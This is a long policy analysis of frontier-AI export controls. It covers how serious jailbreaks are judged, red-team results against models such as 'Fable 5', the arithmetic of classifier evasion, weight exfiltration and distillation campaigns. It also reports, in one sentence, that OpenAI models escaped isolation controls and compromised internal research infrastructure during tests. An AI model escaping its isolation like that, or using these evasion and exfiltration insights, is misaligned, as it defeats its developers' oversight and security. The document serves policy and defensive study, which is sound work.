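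CAISI's method also shows that a lag of a few months between models can mean a large difference in capability. CAISI assigns each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. CAISI fits these values to all the test results and rescales them so that each additional 200 points of ability roughly triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about twelve times as high.

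A model can be only a few months behind and still be much less capable. yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model only 3.4 months older. On the index used for that calculation, however, GLM-5.2 scored 51 and Fable 5 scored 60.

All these figures also measure only how old a closed model was when an open one matched it. An official deciding on a control needs to know how long open models will take to match today's best closed model. AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

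### What four to seven months would buy

Suppose a developer releases a closed model, and an open model with the same cyber skills follows four to seven months later. A control that starts on the day of the closed model's release can deny those skills to its targets for four to seven months at most. If the lag is *L* months and the government acts *d* months after release, the limit is *L − d* months. Officials who take two months to act can therefore deny the skills for at most two to five months. If they lift the control after eighteen days, as Lutnick did in June, the limit is eighteen days.

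The real gain is smaller if some of the targets get access under false names or can manage with an older open model. But a government that imposed the same control on every new model could keep its targets permanently a few months behind. That lag could matter a lot to a military competing with another, but it would matter less to a criminal who attacks hospitals running old, unpatched software, because last year's model may be good enough for that. Developers of open models can also lengthen the delay themselves. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while vetted security partners tested it, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

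AISI calls the gap between closed and open models "preparation time" for defenders. A software company could use those months to search its code for flaws with the closed model, fix them and send out an update, which customers then have to install. Four months is probably enough to deal with many of the worst flaws in popular, well-maintained programs. It is much less likely to be enough for factory equipment or medical devices that no longer get updates, which their owners may have to disconnect or put behind extra protection.

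Defenders can only do this if they have the model. The June order took it away from every foreign defender, and the first exemptions went to American institutions. American companies and hospitals run software written abroad, so an unfixed flaw in a German program can put them at risk. A government that wants a control to give defenders time should therefore exempt trusted defenders, including foreign ones, from the first day.

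The same months would probably buy less against biological weapons, since developing, testing and manufacturing a new vaccine usually takes longer than that.

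## Judging a reported jailbreak

A reported jailbreak justifies restricting a model only if it gives people dangerous help that they could not easily get elsewhere and the provider cannot fix the flaw before they use it. To judge that, an official has to know what the safeguards were supposed to block, what got through, and how other models respond to the same request. The word "jailbreak" is not enough to go on, because people use it both for a trick that gets a model to review harmless code and for one that gets it to write ransomware.

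### What the safeguards are meant to block

In July, Anthropic published a list of what it wants Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers to stop. The list sorts requests into four groups. An "exploit" here is code that takes advantage of a flaw in software.

| Group | Examples | What Anthropic intends |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
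| High-risk dual use | Break-in tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block, until it can better check who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many, but block a large share |
| Benign | Debugging, repairing known flaws, analysing logs | Allow, apart from mistakes |

Anthropic tries to stop Fable from finding vulnerabilities that only Fable or a top human expert could find. It doesn't try to block the rest, because defenders need to find vulnerabilities too. This distinction is sensible but difficult for a classifier to make, because nobody knows how hard a program's flaws are to find until someone has found them.

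Partly for that reason, Anthropic blocks more than it needs to, and it calls the extra blocking a safety margin. Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 100 for danger, and most harmful requests score above 70. A provider that blocked everything above 70 would miss a harmful request that scored 65, so it might block everything above 40 instead. Most of the requests between 40 and 70 are harmless, but they would be blocked too. Anthropic says it launched Fable with a much larger margin than it had used in any earlier launch.

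### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

When a classifier has a safety margin, meaning it also blocks requests that are probably harmless, some jailbreaks do very little harm. In what Anthropic calls a minor jailbreak, a user gets an answer to a request inside that margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one particular dangerous behaviour. A universal jailbreak lets an attacker move from one dangerous task to the next without finding a new trick each time. On 30 June Anthropic classified all the jailbreaks of Fable reported by then as minor.

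Testers don't agree on what counts as a "universal" jailbreak. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety research non-profit FAR.AI, counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than 75 per cent of harmful requests in at least one field, such as cyber attack or chemical weapons. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, treats universality as a matter of degree: a jailbreak may work for one prompt, for many prompts in one field, or for many prompts in several fields. When a developer announces that nobody has found a universal jailbreak, the meaning therefore depends on which definition the developer is using.

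CNAS also separates breadth from depth. Some jailbreaks work for a single question and answer, some for a longer conversation, and some for a long task that the model carries out by itself with software tools. Depth matters a lot for cyber attacks. If an attack has 32 steps that all need the jailbreak, and the jailbreak gets each one past the safeguards 90 per cent of the time, the chance of getting through them all without a retry is 0.9³², or about 3 per cent. The same jailbreak would get a chemistry question that needs only one answer past the safeguards 90 per cent of the time.

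### Scoring severity

When the Commerce Department acted in June, developers and governments had no common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic proposed one on 30 June, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It has four criteria:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have, including weaker AI models.
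- Breadth is the number of different offensive tasks or targets for which the same technique works.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into an attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

In its July draft, Anthropic added the scores for the four criteria to get a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with each level meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0, however easy or well known it is. Assessors may raise the calculated level, for example if a narrow technique reveals a critical flaw in widely used software, but they may not lower it.

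Capability gain depends on when the jailbreak occurs. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before it became public in December 2021 would have been serious, because by assumption nothing else could find it. The same jailbreak today would score zero for capability gain, since every scanner detects the flaw.

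The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, has since released a similar scale. Kumari, in *Explained*, describes it as a common way to measure attempts to bypass cybersecurity safeguards. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, assessors score four criteria from 0 to 3. One of these is capability gain, where a 3 means that the jailbroken model is about as capable of attacks as it would be with no safeguards. This score also limits how much the others can count, so a technique that is famous and easy but adds little capability should not get a high rating. The Forum is taking comments on version 1.0 until 21 December and advises against relying on it in the meantime.

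The most obvious problem with these scales is that the companies that wrote them sell the models that others will use them to judge. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* made this complaint about the June proposal, which Anthropic published while defending itself over a jailbreak that scores zero on the proposal's first criterion. This conflict of interest does not make the criterion wrong. CNAS, which sells no models, arrived at a similar one, an axis that runs from capabilities that are already available to severe harms that are otherwise out of reach.

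One careless developer can lower the scores of jailbreaks found in everyone else's models. Suppose a rival releases an equally capable model that anyone can jailbreak for $100. If assessors count that model as an existing tool, a new jailbreak of Fable adds nothing and scores zero, even though attackers now have two sources of help. Assessors could avoid this by comparing the jailbreak only with what models do when their safeguards work, but then they would overstate what an attacker gains in practice. An official deciding whether to restrict one model should still count the rival's jailbroken model, because the restriction won't prevent an attack if the attacker can use that model instead, while someone setting rules for the whole industry needs the comparison with working safeguards.

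0DIN's older scale, *Jailbreak Evaluation*, treats this question differently. It bases 40 per cent of the score on how many developers and models a technique affects, so a technique that works on every developer's models is rated as more serious than one that works on a single model. This helps a security team decide what to fix first. But a high score on this part would be a reason against imposing an export control on one company, because the technique also works on other developers' models.

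### What Amazon's researchers found

Anthropic has described the Amazon report twice, and the second description is more serious than the first. On 12 June Anthropic said it had seen a demonstration in which the technique identified a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It said the technique was essentially to ask Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. On 30 June Anthropic added that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit the flaw.

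Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. It says that many of them, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it names as tested on the exploit could write the same demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model. Anthropic concluded that the technique had only reached the safety margin and had unlocked routine defensive work.

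The exploit doesn't fit this conclusion very well. In its July list, Anthropic puts exploit writing in the high-risk group and says it automatically blocks Fable from writing them. Fable therefore seems to have produced something its classifiers were supposed to stop, even if the result was useless to an attacker who had any of the other eight models. That would be a failure of the safeguards to work as designed, but Anthropic's comparison is strong evidence that this particular exploit didn't increase the danger to anyone.

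The administration's public case relied more on who had found the jailbreak than on what it did. CNAS notes that the jailbreak's severity was still in dispute on 26 June. Some outside practitioners sided with Anthropic. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told ClearanceJobs that the reported request was an ordinary code review and that, from what he had seen, no jailbreak had occurred. Techzine also judged the jailbreak minor at most, but admitted that it knew very little about the specifics.

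Almost everything public about the report's contents comes from Anthropic, so the four criteria can only be applied provisionally.

| Criterion | What the public account suggests | What an assessor would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | None, if Anthropic's comparison is right | The technique's results on flaws that weaker models miss |
| Breadth | More than one flaw, in at least one body of code | Trials on other programs and other kinds of flaw |
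| Ease of weaponisation | Little prompting skill needed; more to turn a flaw into an attack | The number of tries, and how much experts had to correct |
| Discoverability | Known to a trusted tester, but simple enough for others to hit on | Logs showing whether anyone else had used it |

The technique might well score above zero on the last three criteria. It scores level 0 overall only because of the first criterion, and the public evidence on that criterion is incomplete. Anthropic showed that weaker models could find the flaws that Amazon's researchers happened to find with Fable. It did not publish a test of whether the same technique would get Fable to find harder flaws. It also did not say how many attempts the weaker models had, or whether they got hints about where to look.

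A tester with access to both models could fill much of this gap by collecting flaws that Mythos 5 finds and Opus 4.8 does not, then asking Fable to find them using Amazon's technique. If Fable found them, the jailbreak would give an attacker something new, and the government would have had good reason to worry. If the classifiers still intervened, or if Fable found only the easy flaws, Anthropic was right. CAISI may have run a similar test. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards before and after the repair and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the researchers meant the old safeguards too, it is hard to see why those warranted an export control, but only Anthropic has publicly reported this verdict.

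The repair was a new classifier aimed at Amazon's technique. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* objected that it detects one known request and leaves the ability in the model, so it does nothing about undiscovered techniques. The objection is correct, but it applies to every classifier. Passing blocked requests to Opus 4.8 also seems odd, because by Anthropic's own account that model could find the same vulnerabilities. A user who tries Amazon's technique may get much the same answer from the older model unless its own safeguards intervene.

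### What testers have found since late 2025

AISI has broken the safeguards of every system it has tested, but doing so now takes much longer. In the December 2025 talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) reported that the time needed had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models in six months. Developers had concentrated on the worst dangers, so getting help with biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. According to Computer Weekly, AISI's report on AI trends that month described the same increase, from minutes to several hours over a few generations of models.

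Davies found that differences in general capability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in models' resistance to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097), and he attributed the progress in resistance to engineering effort. This should encourage governments, because it means a developer with weak safeguards could improve them if it chose to spend the money.

The defenders' best result came in January 2026. CNAS reports that testers found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's safeguards in more than 1,700 hours of testing and 198,000 attempts, although they did find narrower ones. A month later, AISI announced an automated method that produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In April, AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours.

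AISI also tested the version of Fable 5 that Anthropic launched. According to SC Media, AISI took a few hours to develop a jailbreak that worked for single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two days, it had extended the jailbreak to harmful multi-step tasks, but it never got Fable to complete a long attack. AISI called the results interim and warned that the time taken did not measure how robust Fable was compared with other models, because AISI had to adapt its methods to a new kind of test.

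This finding is more relevant to Fable's safety than the Amazon report. AISI's jailbreak reached exploitation, which Anthropic wants to block, and it covered a range of questions. Anthropic nevertheless said on 12 June that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. Both can be true if "universal" means working for long tasks or for a wider range of attacks, but someone who read only Anthropic's statement would probably think Fable had held up better than it did. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report published at launch, more carefully described breaking the cyber safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

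Two other testers got through Fable's safeguards in June. Hall (2026), of 0DIN, which tests AI models commercially, reported in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that 11 jailbreaks known from earlier work succeeded against Fable on its first day, compared with 91 against Opus 4.8 and 130 against Opus 4.7. The June shutdown cut his testing short, which may explain some of the drop. Franco (2026), of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, made hundreds of thousands of automated attempts on Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, covering 7,826 harmful aims, and had three other AI models check each apparent success. He concluded that even the best models remain "reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure".

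In July FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four companies' models. Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks for the attacks from papers, code repositories and online forums. They combined these in 1,000 random ways and 500 ways chosen by experts, then counted how many combinations met their 75 per cent rule for a universal jailbreak.

| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random combinations | Universal, of 500 chosen by experts | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
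|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), warns that a clean result does not certify that a model is safe. If a share *p* of all combinations works, the chance of finding none in 1,000 random draws is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which stays above 5 per cent as long as *p* is below about 0.3 per cent. Timm and colleagues put the number of possible combinations at more than 100 million, so around 300,000 could still work against a model even if none in the random sample did.

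They also left out attacks that adapt to the model's answers, which are among the strongest. This affected the result for GPT-5.5, where FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak, although AISI had found one within six hours in April. An official who reads that a model "resisted all attacks" should therefore ask whether the attackers could learn from their failures.

The best-protected models have become much harder to jailbreak, but none has proved impossible. Resistance to jailbreaks now differs more between companies than between most successive models. Fable was one of the best-defended models on sale when the government restricted it in June, although models with weaker defenses might also have been less useful to an attacker.

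### What a 99 per cent filter achieves

The success rate of over 99 per cent that Anthropic reports for its new classifier sounds close to perfect, but attackers can try more than once. If a filter blocks each attempt with probability 0.99, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts gets through is

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

This is about 10 per cent for 10 attempts, 63 per cent for 100, and more than 99 per cent for 500.

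Real attempts are not independent, because a classifier tends to treat similar requests alike. Suppose a filter blocks 99 per cent of phrasings because it always catches 99 particular phrasings of a request and always misses the hundredth. An attacker who picks one phrasing at random and sends it 100 times has a 1 per cent chance of success, since repeating a blocked phrasing never helps. An attacker who tries all 100 phrasings is certain to succeed, and can then reuse the one that worked or post it on a forum. An attacker who picks a phrasing at random for each of 100 attempts has about a 63 per cent chance, so the chance of success depends on how the attacker chooses phrasings as well as on the share the filter blocks.

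Monitoring helps because failed attempts leave traces. Suppose the provider has a 5 per cent chance of closing an account after each blocked attempt. If attempts are independent, an attacker's chance of succeeding within 100 tries falls from 63 per cent to about 17 per cent, because they will usually lose the account first. Attackers can open new accounts, and using four raises the chance to 52 per cent. It is therefore useful for a provider to link accounts that belong to the same person, for example through payment details. Monitoring can also stop an attack already under way, which matters for a long intrusion into a network but hardly at all for a dangerous recipe that arrives in a single answer.

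Anthropic adds that when Amazon's technique gets past the new classifier, the answer may still not be detailed enough to help an attacker. If so, the chance of real harm is lower than any of these figures. The 99 per cent figure also applies only to that technique, so it doesn't measure how well Fable would resist a new one.

### The cost in false alarms

Providers can block more attacks by setting classifiers to flag more requests, but this also blocks more legitimate users. If a million people each send a model one request a day, and one in 10,000 of them is malicious, there are 100 malicious users and 999,900 legitimate ones. A classifier that catches 99 per cent of malicious requests and wrongly flags 1 per cent of legitimate ones will block 99 of the malicious users and 9,999 of the legitimate ones, or about 101 legitimate users for every malicious one. If one user in 1,000 were malicious,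 the ratio would still be about ten to one.

A provider that closed every flagged account in the first example would be wrong about 99 per cent of the time, so its staff have to look for repeated or clearly dangerous requests instead.

False alarms affect heavy users of a model more. If each legitimate request has a 1 per cent chance of being wrongly blocked, and the errors are independent, a programmer who sends 20 requests a day has an 18 per cent chance of at least one wrong block that day. Security staff are affected even more, because their ordinary work looks like an attack.

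At launch, Fable's safeguards intervened in at most 5 per cent of sessions, and some of those interventions were correct, so false alarms affected fewer. They also disrupted users less than a refusal would, because Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic gave no figure for the extra false alarms from the new classifier. A columnist at the law firm Steptoe wrote that Fable had declined to answer bland patent questions because the patents covered pharmaceutical products, and that it seemed even more restrictive after its return. That is one person's impression, and the biology classifiers are more likely than the new cyber classifier to have caused the patent problem.

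Anthropic has since reduced some of these problems. It reported in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) that an update had cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85 per cent in its tests, which means it later judged most of the earlier switches unnecessary. For Fable 5.1, released in September, Anthropic chose a wider cyber safety margin because the model was more capable, but said that the model produced fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch. It also said it had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak. If these claims are right, better classifiers can improve both safety and convenience, but the improvements took months and could not have been made for an official who wanted a fix within an afternoon.

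### Whether "no jailbreaks" can be a condition of release

If a government allowed the release only of models without jailbreaks, no current model would qualify. AISI has jailbroken every system it has tested, and MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks, found that none of 39 models kept its normal safety rating under jailbreak attack. Anthropic said on 12 June that treating a narrow jailbreak as grounds for a recall would halt new releases across the industry. The company had an interest in saying so, but the independent tests support its claim.

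Testers also could not confirm that a model met the condition, because even a month of failed attempts would not prove that no jailbreak exists. Anthropic itself expects someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak for Fable.

People might also stop reporting jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, but that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell them. If any report could take a product off the market, developers would have reason to discourage testers, and competitors to hire them.

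There is still a serious case for a strict standard where a single success could be catastrophic. If a jailbreak added a one in 10,000 chance per year of an attack that killed a million people, the expected toll would be 100 deaths a year. Fixing the vulnerability afterwards would not help much, since nobody can take back instructions for a pathogen from the person who has them. The usual argument for tolerating narrow jailbreaks, that monitoring will catch the attacker before they finish, also fails if the attacker needs only one answer.

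Anthropic said in its System Card that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced actors with chemical and biological threats. It judged that the model fell short of its threshold for helping to create novel weapons, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, so the public's access to whatever dangerous help the model can give depends on Fable's biology safeguards.

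Advocates of a strict standard can also answer the objection that no model would pass. A developer whose safeguards fall short has options besides general release. It could offer the model only to vetted users, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5, or try to train a version without the dangerous knowledge. The standard would delay one dangerous ability and leave the rest of the model on sale. It would mainly burden legitimate researchers in the affected field, and it would be hardest to justify where open-weight models already gave the same help.

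A workable strict condition would have to say how hard testers must try. For example, a government could require that independent testers, using attacks that adapt to the model, spend 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak for biological weapons. It could set a lower bar for cyber attacks, where narrow jailbreaks matter less and providers have more time to react, and require a repair within a fixed number of days. After a release, officials could match their response to the severity of what testers find. The options CNAS lists range from a patch to a complete shutdown, with wider changes to the safeguards and access only for verified users in between.

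The Amazon technique, as Anthropic describes it, would have called for a patch. A technique that reliably got Fable to find and exploit flaws no other model could find would have justified a much stronger response, including a temporary shutdown if the repair took weeks. Any threshold would have to apply to every developer whose model is comparably dangerous, or attackers would switch to the model that FAR.AI broke for $58.

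## Judging the risk of stolen weights and copied models

After Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier and deployed it for every user. It could not have added the classifier to a stolen copy, and the thief could probably also have removed the model's refusal training cheaply. In a report on Chinese open-weight models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) put the cost of stripping the safeguards from Z.ai's newest model at a few thousand dollars of computing power. There is no obvious reason it would cost much more with stolen weights.

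A developer also loses account monitoring when someone else runs a stolen copy of its model. Anthropic has found and banned accounts that used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, and CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* notes that the company could do this partly because it runs the model itself. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights, a thief who copied the public version would also get the restricted one.

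Stolen weights are still of limited use. Running a very large model takes many expensive chips, and the stolen copy does not improve when the developer releases a new version. If open-weight models catch up within four to seven months, the thief's advantage over anyone using a free model lasts about that long.

### How long it takes to copy a terabyte

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A connection that carries one gigabit (a billion bits) per second can send it in 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. The transfer takes much longer if the developer limits how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights.

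| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |
| 0.5 megabits per second | 185 days |

A longer transfer gives the security team more chances to notice it. If the team has a 2 per cent chance per day of spotting an unauthorised transfer, it will catch one that lasts 2.2 hours about 0.2 per cent of the time, and one that lasts six months about 97 per cent of the time.

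A popular service cannot set a very low limit on outgoing data, though, because it has to send answers to its users. If 100,000 people each receive 200 bytes of text per second, 160 megabits leave the data centre every second, enough for a terabyte in about 14 hours. The provider therefore also has to make sure that only answers can leave by that route.

BIS dealt with both problems in the January 2025 rule, whose text is in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). For controlled weights, it required data centre operators to determine the data rate each interface needs for its proper purpose and block anything faster. If that rate still allowed someone to extract the weights within six months, the operator had to restrict the interface to a narrow, well-defined API and secure that API against extraction. Extracting a one-terabyte model in six months takes about half a megabit per second,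 so any busy public service would have had to meet these API requirements.

### Which attackers the protection would stop

In 2024 Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, proposed five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each level describes the strongest kind of attacker that a developer should be able to stop:

1. amateurs;
2. professionals looking for easy targets;
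3. criminal syndicates and insiders;
4. the routine operations of leading state hacking agencies;
5. the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

They thought developers could not yet reach the fifth level and would need help from government security agencies to do so.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that two people authorise access to weights and early limits on outgoing data. It had designed them mainly to stop sophisticated attackers who do not work for a state, which is close to RAND's third security level. Lutnick's letter a year later cited foreign military-intelligence users, who belong in the fourth or fifth level. Anthropic may have improved its security a good deal by then, but an official who fears theft by a state would need to know whether it had.

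Developers also have to protect their systems against their own models. OpenAI reported that during tests in July 2026, its models got around the controls isolating them from the internet and compromised parts of the company's internal research infrastructure (cited in Hansen, 2026, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*). The incident shows that isolation can fail inside a leading laboratory, though it was not a theft of weights.

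### What happened to Mythos Preview

There seems to be no publicly confirmed theft of a leading closed model's weights in 2025 or 2026. This is weak reassurance, because a skilled thief can avoid detection and a victim may choose not to disclose the theft. Some people are confirmed to have used models without permission, and press reports sometimes describe these cases as if the model itself had been stolen.

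The best-known case involves Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic released to selected partners in April 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that a small group in a private online forum got access on the day of the announcement and kept using the model, though not for cybersecurity work. Bloomberg, which broke the story, saw screenshots and a live demonstration. Fortune (2026) reported that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group also used information from an earlier breach at Mercor, an AI training start-up.

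Anthropic said it was investigating access through a supplier's systems and had no evidence that the intrusion had reached its own core systems, according to The Next Web. By that account, the group did not obtain the weights and used the model on machines where Anthropic could still cut off access. None of these reports connects the group to China, so the White House's reported suspicion in June that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos is a separate claim, with less public evidence.

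METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had a similar problem in March. Attackers stole a key that let METR's software use a developer's public models, and used about $600,000 worth of model access in three weeks, according to SC Media's *METR discloses 2 security incidents, including $600,000 model credit theft* (2026). METR did not notice immediately because it normally uses the models heavily and had set no spending limit on the key. In May, other attackers probed METR's public systems, trying to reach frontier models.

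Both cases involved outside organisations that had legitimate access. A government that approves a list of trusted partners also relies on those partners' suppliers and on how carefully they protect their passwords.

### The risk from insiders

Weights have leaked through people who were allowed to have them. In 2023 somebody posted Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers. In 2024 the chief executive of the French developer Mistral said an employee of an early customer had leaked one of Mistral's models. Requiring an export licence would not have prevented either leak if the government had approved the recipient.

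These cases and the contractor's role in the Mythos incident are reason to take the risk from insiders seriously, but they are too few to show how often insiders steal weights, or whether foreign employees are more likely to do so than American ones. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, published by Homeland Security News Wire, reports that administration officials had considered barring foreign employees of American laboratories from frontier models, but dropped the idea after companies objected. It argues for published rules that vet people by the risk of their role, with most attention to those with access to weights, source code or unreleased models.

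The January 2025 rule was closer to that approach than the June order was. It required data centre operators to deny unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of an arms-embargoed country. Operators also had to do extra vetting of the continuing ties of people who had worked for companies based there. BIS based this screening on employment history, so it could catch an American who had worked for a sanctioned company, while a Canadian with no such history would pass. Employment history is still a rough guide, since a foreign intelligence service can bribe or blackmail someone with a clean record. BIS also required a programme to detect insider threats among people who had passed the vetting.

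### What a licence requirement does against a thief

An export licence requirement will not deter a foreign intelligence service that is willing to break into a data centre, since theft is already a crime and thieves do not apply for licences. The requirement does give prosecutors another charge against an employee who sends weights abroad, and it gives companies a reason to keep track of where their weights are. Whether it also makes theft harder depends on how the government uses its power to refuse licences.

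A government can use export controls to ban transfers of model weights. This leaves fewer copies to guard but does not make the copy at home more secure. Suppose a company keeps weights at five sites, each with an independent 2 per cent chance of theft per year. The chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10 per cent. A ban that leaves one site reduces it to 2 per cent. If the government instead allows all five sites but requires security that halves the risk at each, the chance falls to about 5 per cent, and the company can still serve foreign customers from nearby data centres.

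BIS combined the two methods in January 2025. It presumed denial for most foreign recipients of the most powerful closed models' weights. But companies with headquarters in the United States or 18 allied countries and territories could store weights in most of the world without applying for a licence each time, on condition that the site was secure. Besides the vetting of staff and the limits on outgoing data, BIS required operators to:

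- meet the controls that the US government uses for its most sensitive unclassified cloud services, and have an accredited outside assessor certify this every year;
- keep the weights on dedicated machines that no other organisation uses;
- put no windows in the rooms that hold the servers;
- either have guards patrolling at all hours or install intrusion detection with a response within 15 minutes.

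These conditions address theft directly, and an assessor can check most of them. They probably would not have stopped the most capable states, since standards for unclassified government systems are not designed to. They also applied mainly to weights that crossed a border, so a developer could avoid them by keeping its weights in the United States, even though the weights were just as attractive to thieves there.

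Nobody learned how well the rule's security requirements worked, because the Commerce Department stopped enforcing the rule before exporters had to comply. The deadlines were 15 May 2025 for most of the rule and January 2026 for the rest, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. As far as reporters described it, Lutnick's June 2026 letter set no standard for protecting the weights of Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

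### What the June memorandum asks of agencies

About a week before that letter, President Trump took a different approach to theft in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He gave the defence and energy secretaries, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the NSA 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies to help secure the most advanced American AI. The agencies may share intelligence about threats, rehearse attacks with the companies, help vet staff, improve data-centre security, and do joint research that companies could not do alone. They may also offer technical support similar to what defence contractors receive.

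Partnerships between the NSA and AI laboratories are probably more useful than a licence requirement against a foreign intelligence service, because the NSA knows things about such services that a private company does not. However, the partnerships are voluntary, so a laboratory with poor security can decline to join.

Trump also ordered a joint strategy with baseline security practices, due within the same 120 days, which ended in early October. It applies to the "national security enterprise", meaning the defence department, the intelligence agencies and others that use national security systems. A developer that sells to those agencies might have to meet the baseline through its contracts, but Trump did not impose it on laboratories generally.

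### How distillation works

Distillation requires no access to the weights. A developer uses a stronger "teacher" model to train its own "student", roughly like this:

1. The developer picks a skill, such as repairing code, and writes a large number of prompts that require it.
2. It sends the prompts to the teacher and saves the answers.
3. It throws out bad answers, for example by running the code to see whether it works.
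4. It trains the student on the prompts and answers that are left.
5. It tests the student and collects more material where the student is weak.

In the fourth step, the student reads a prompt *x* and predicts the teacher's answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If the answer consists of the tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, training adjusts the student's weights θ to reduce

L(θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

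Here p_θ is the probability the student gives to the token the teacher wrote next. L is large when the student gives the teacher's tokens low probabilities, so reducing L makes the student's answers more like the teacher's.

*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (Khaleej Times, 2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes a quite small published example of training one model on another's answers. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further.

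Developers can also use the model they are copying to grade their own model's answers. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, and that such grades can guide reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and training favours those with high scores.

Distillation transfers selected skills and works best for those that show in the text of an answer. The Reuters review concluded that distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced chips. The student model learns little about subjects the teacher model wasn't asked about. It also doesn't automatically acquire the teacher's safeguards, since a developer collecting answers about code has no particular reason to collect refusals. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers waiting for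 other people's breakthroughs.

### The campaigns that American companies reported

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said all three targeted Claude's most distinctive abilities, which are reasoning, coding and using software tools. During its campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

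Anthropic later accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of a larger campaign. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Spread evenly, that is about 26 exchanges per account per day, well within what an ordinary programmer might send. A provider that looked at each account separately would have little reason to suspect any of them. To detect the campaign, it would have to notice that thousands of accounts sent similar questions or shared a means of payment.

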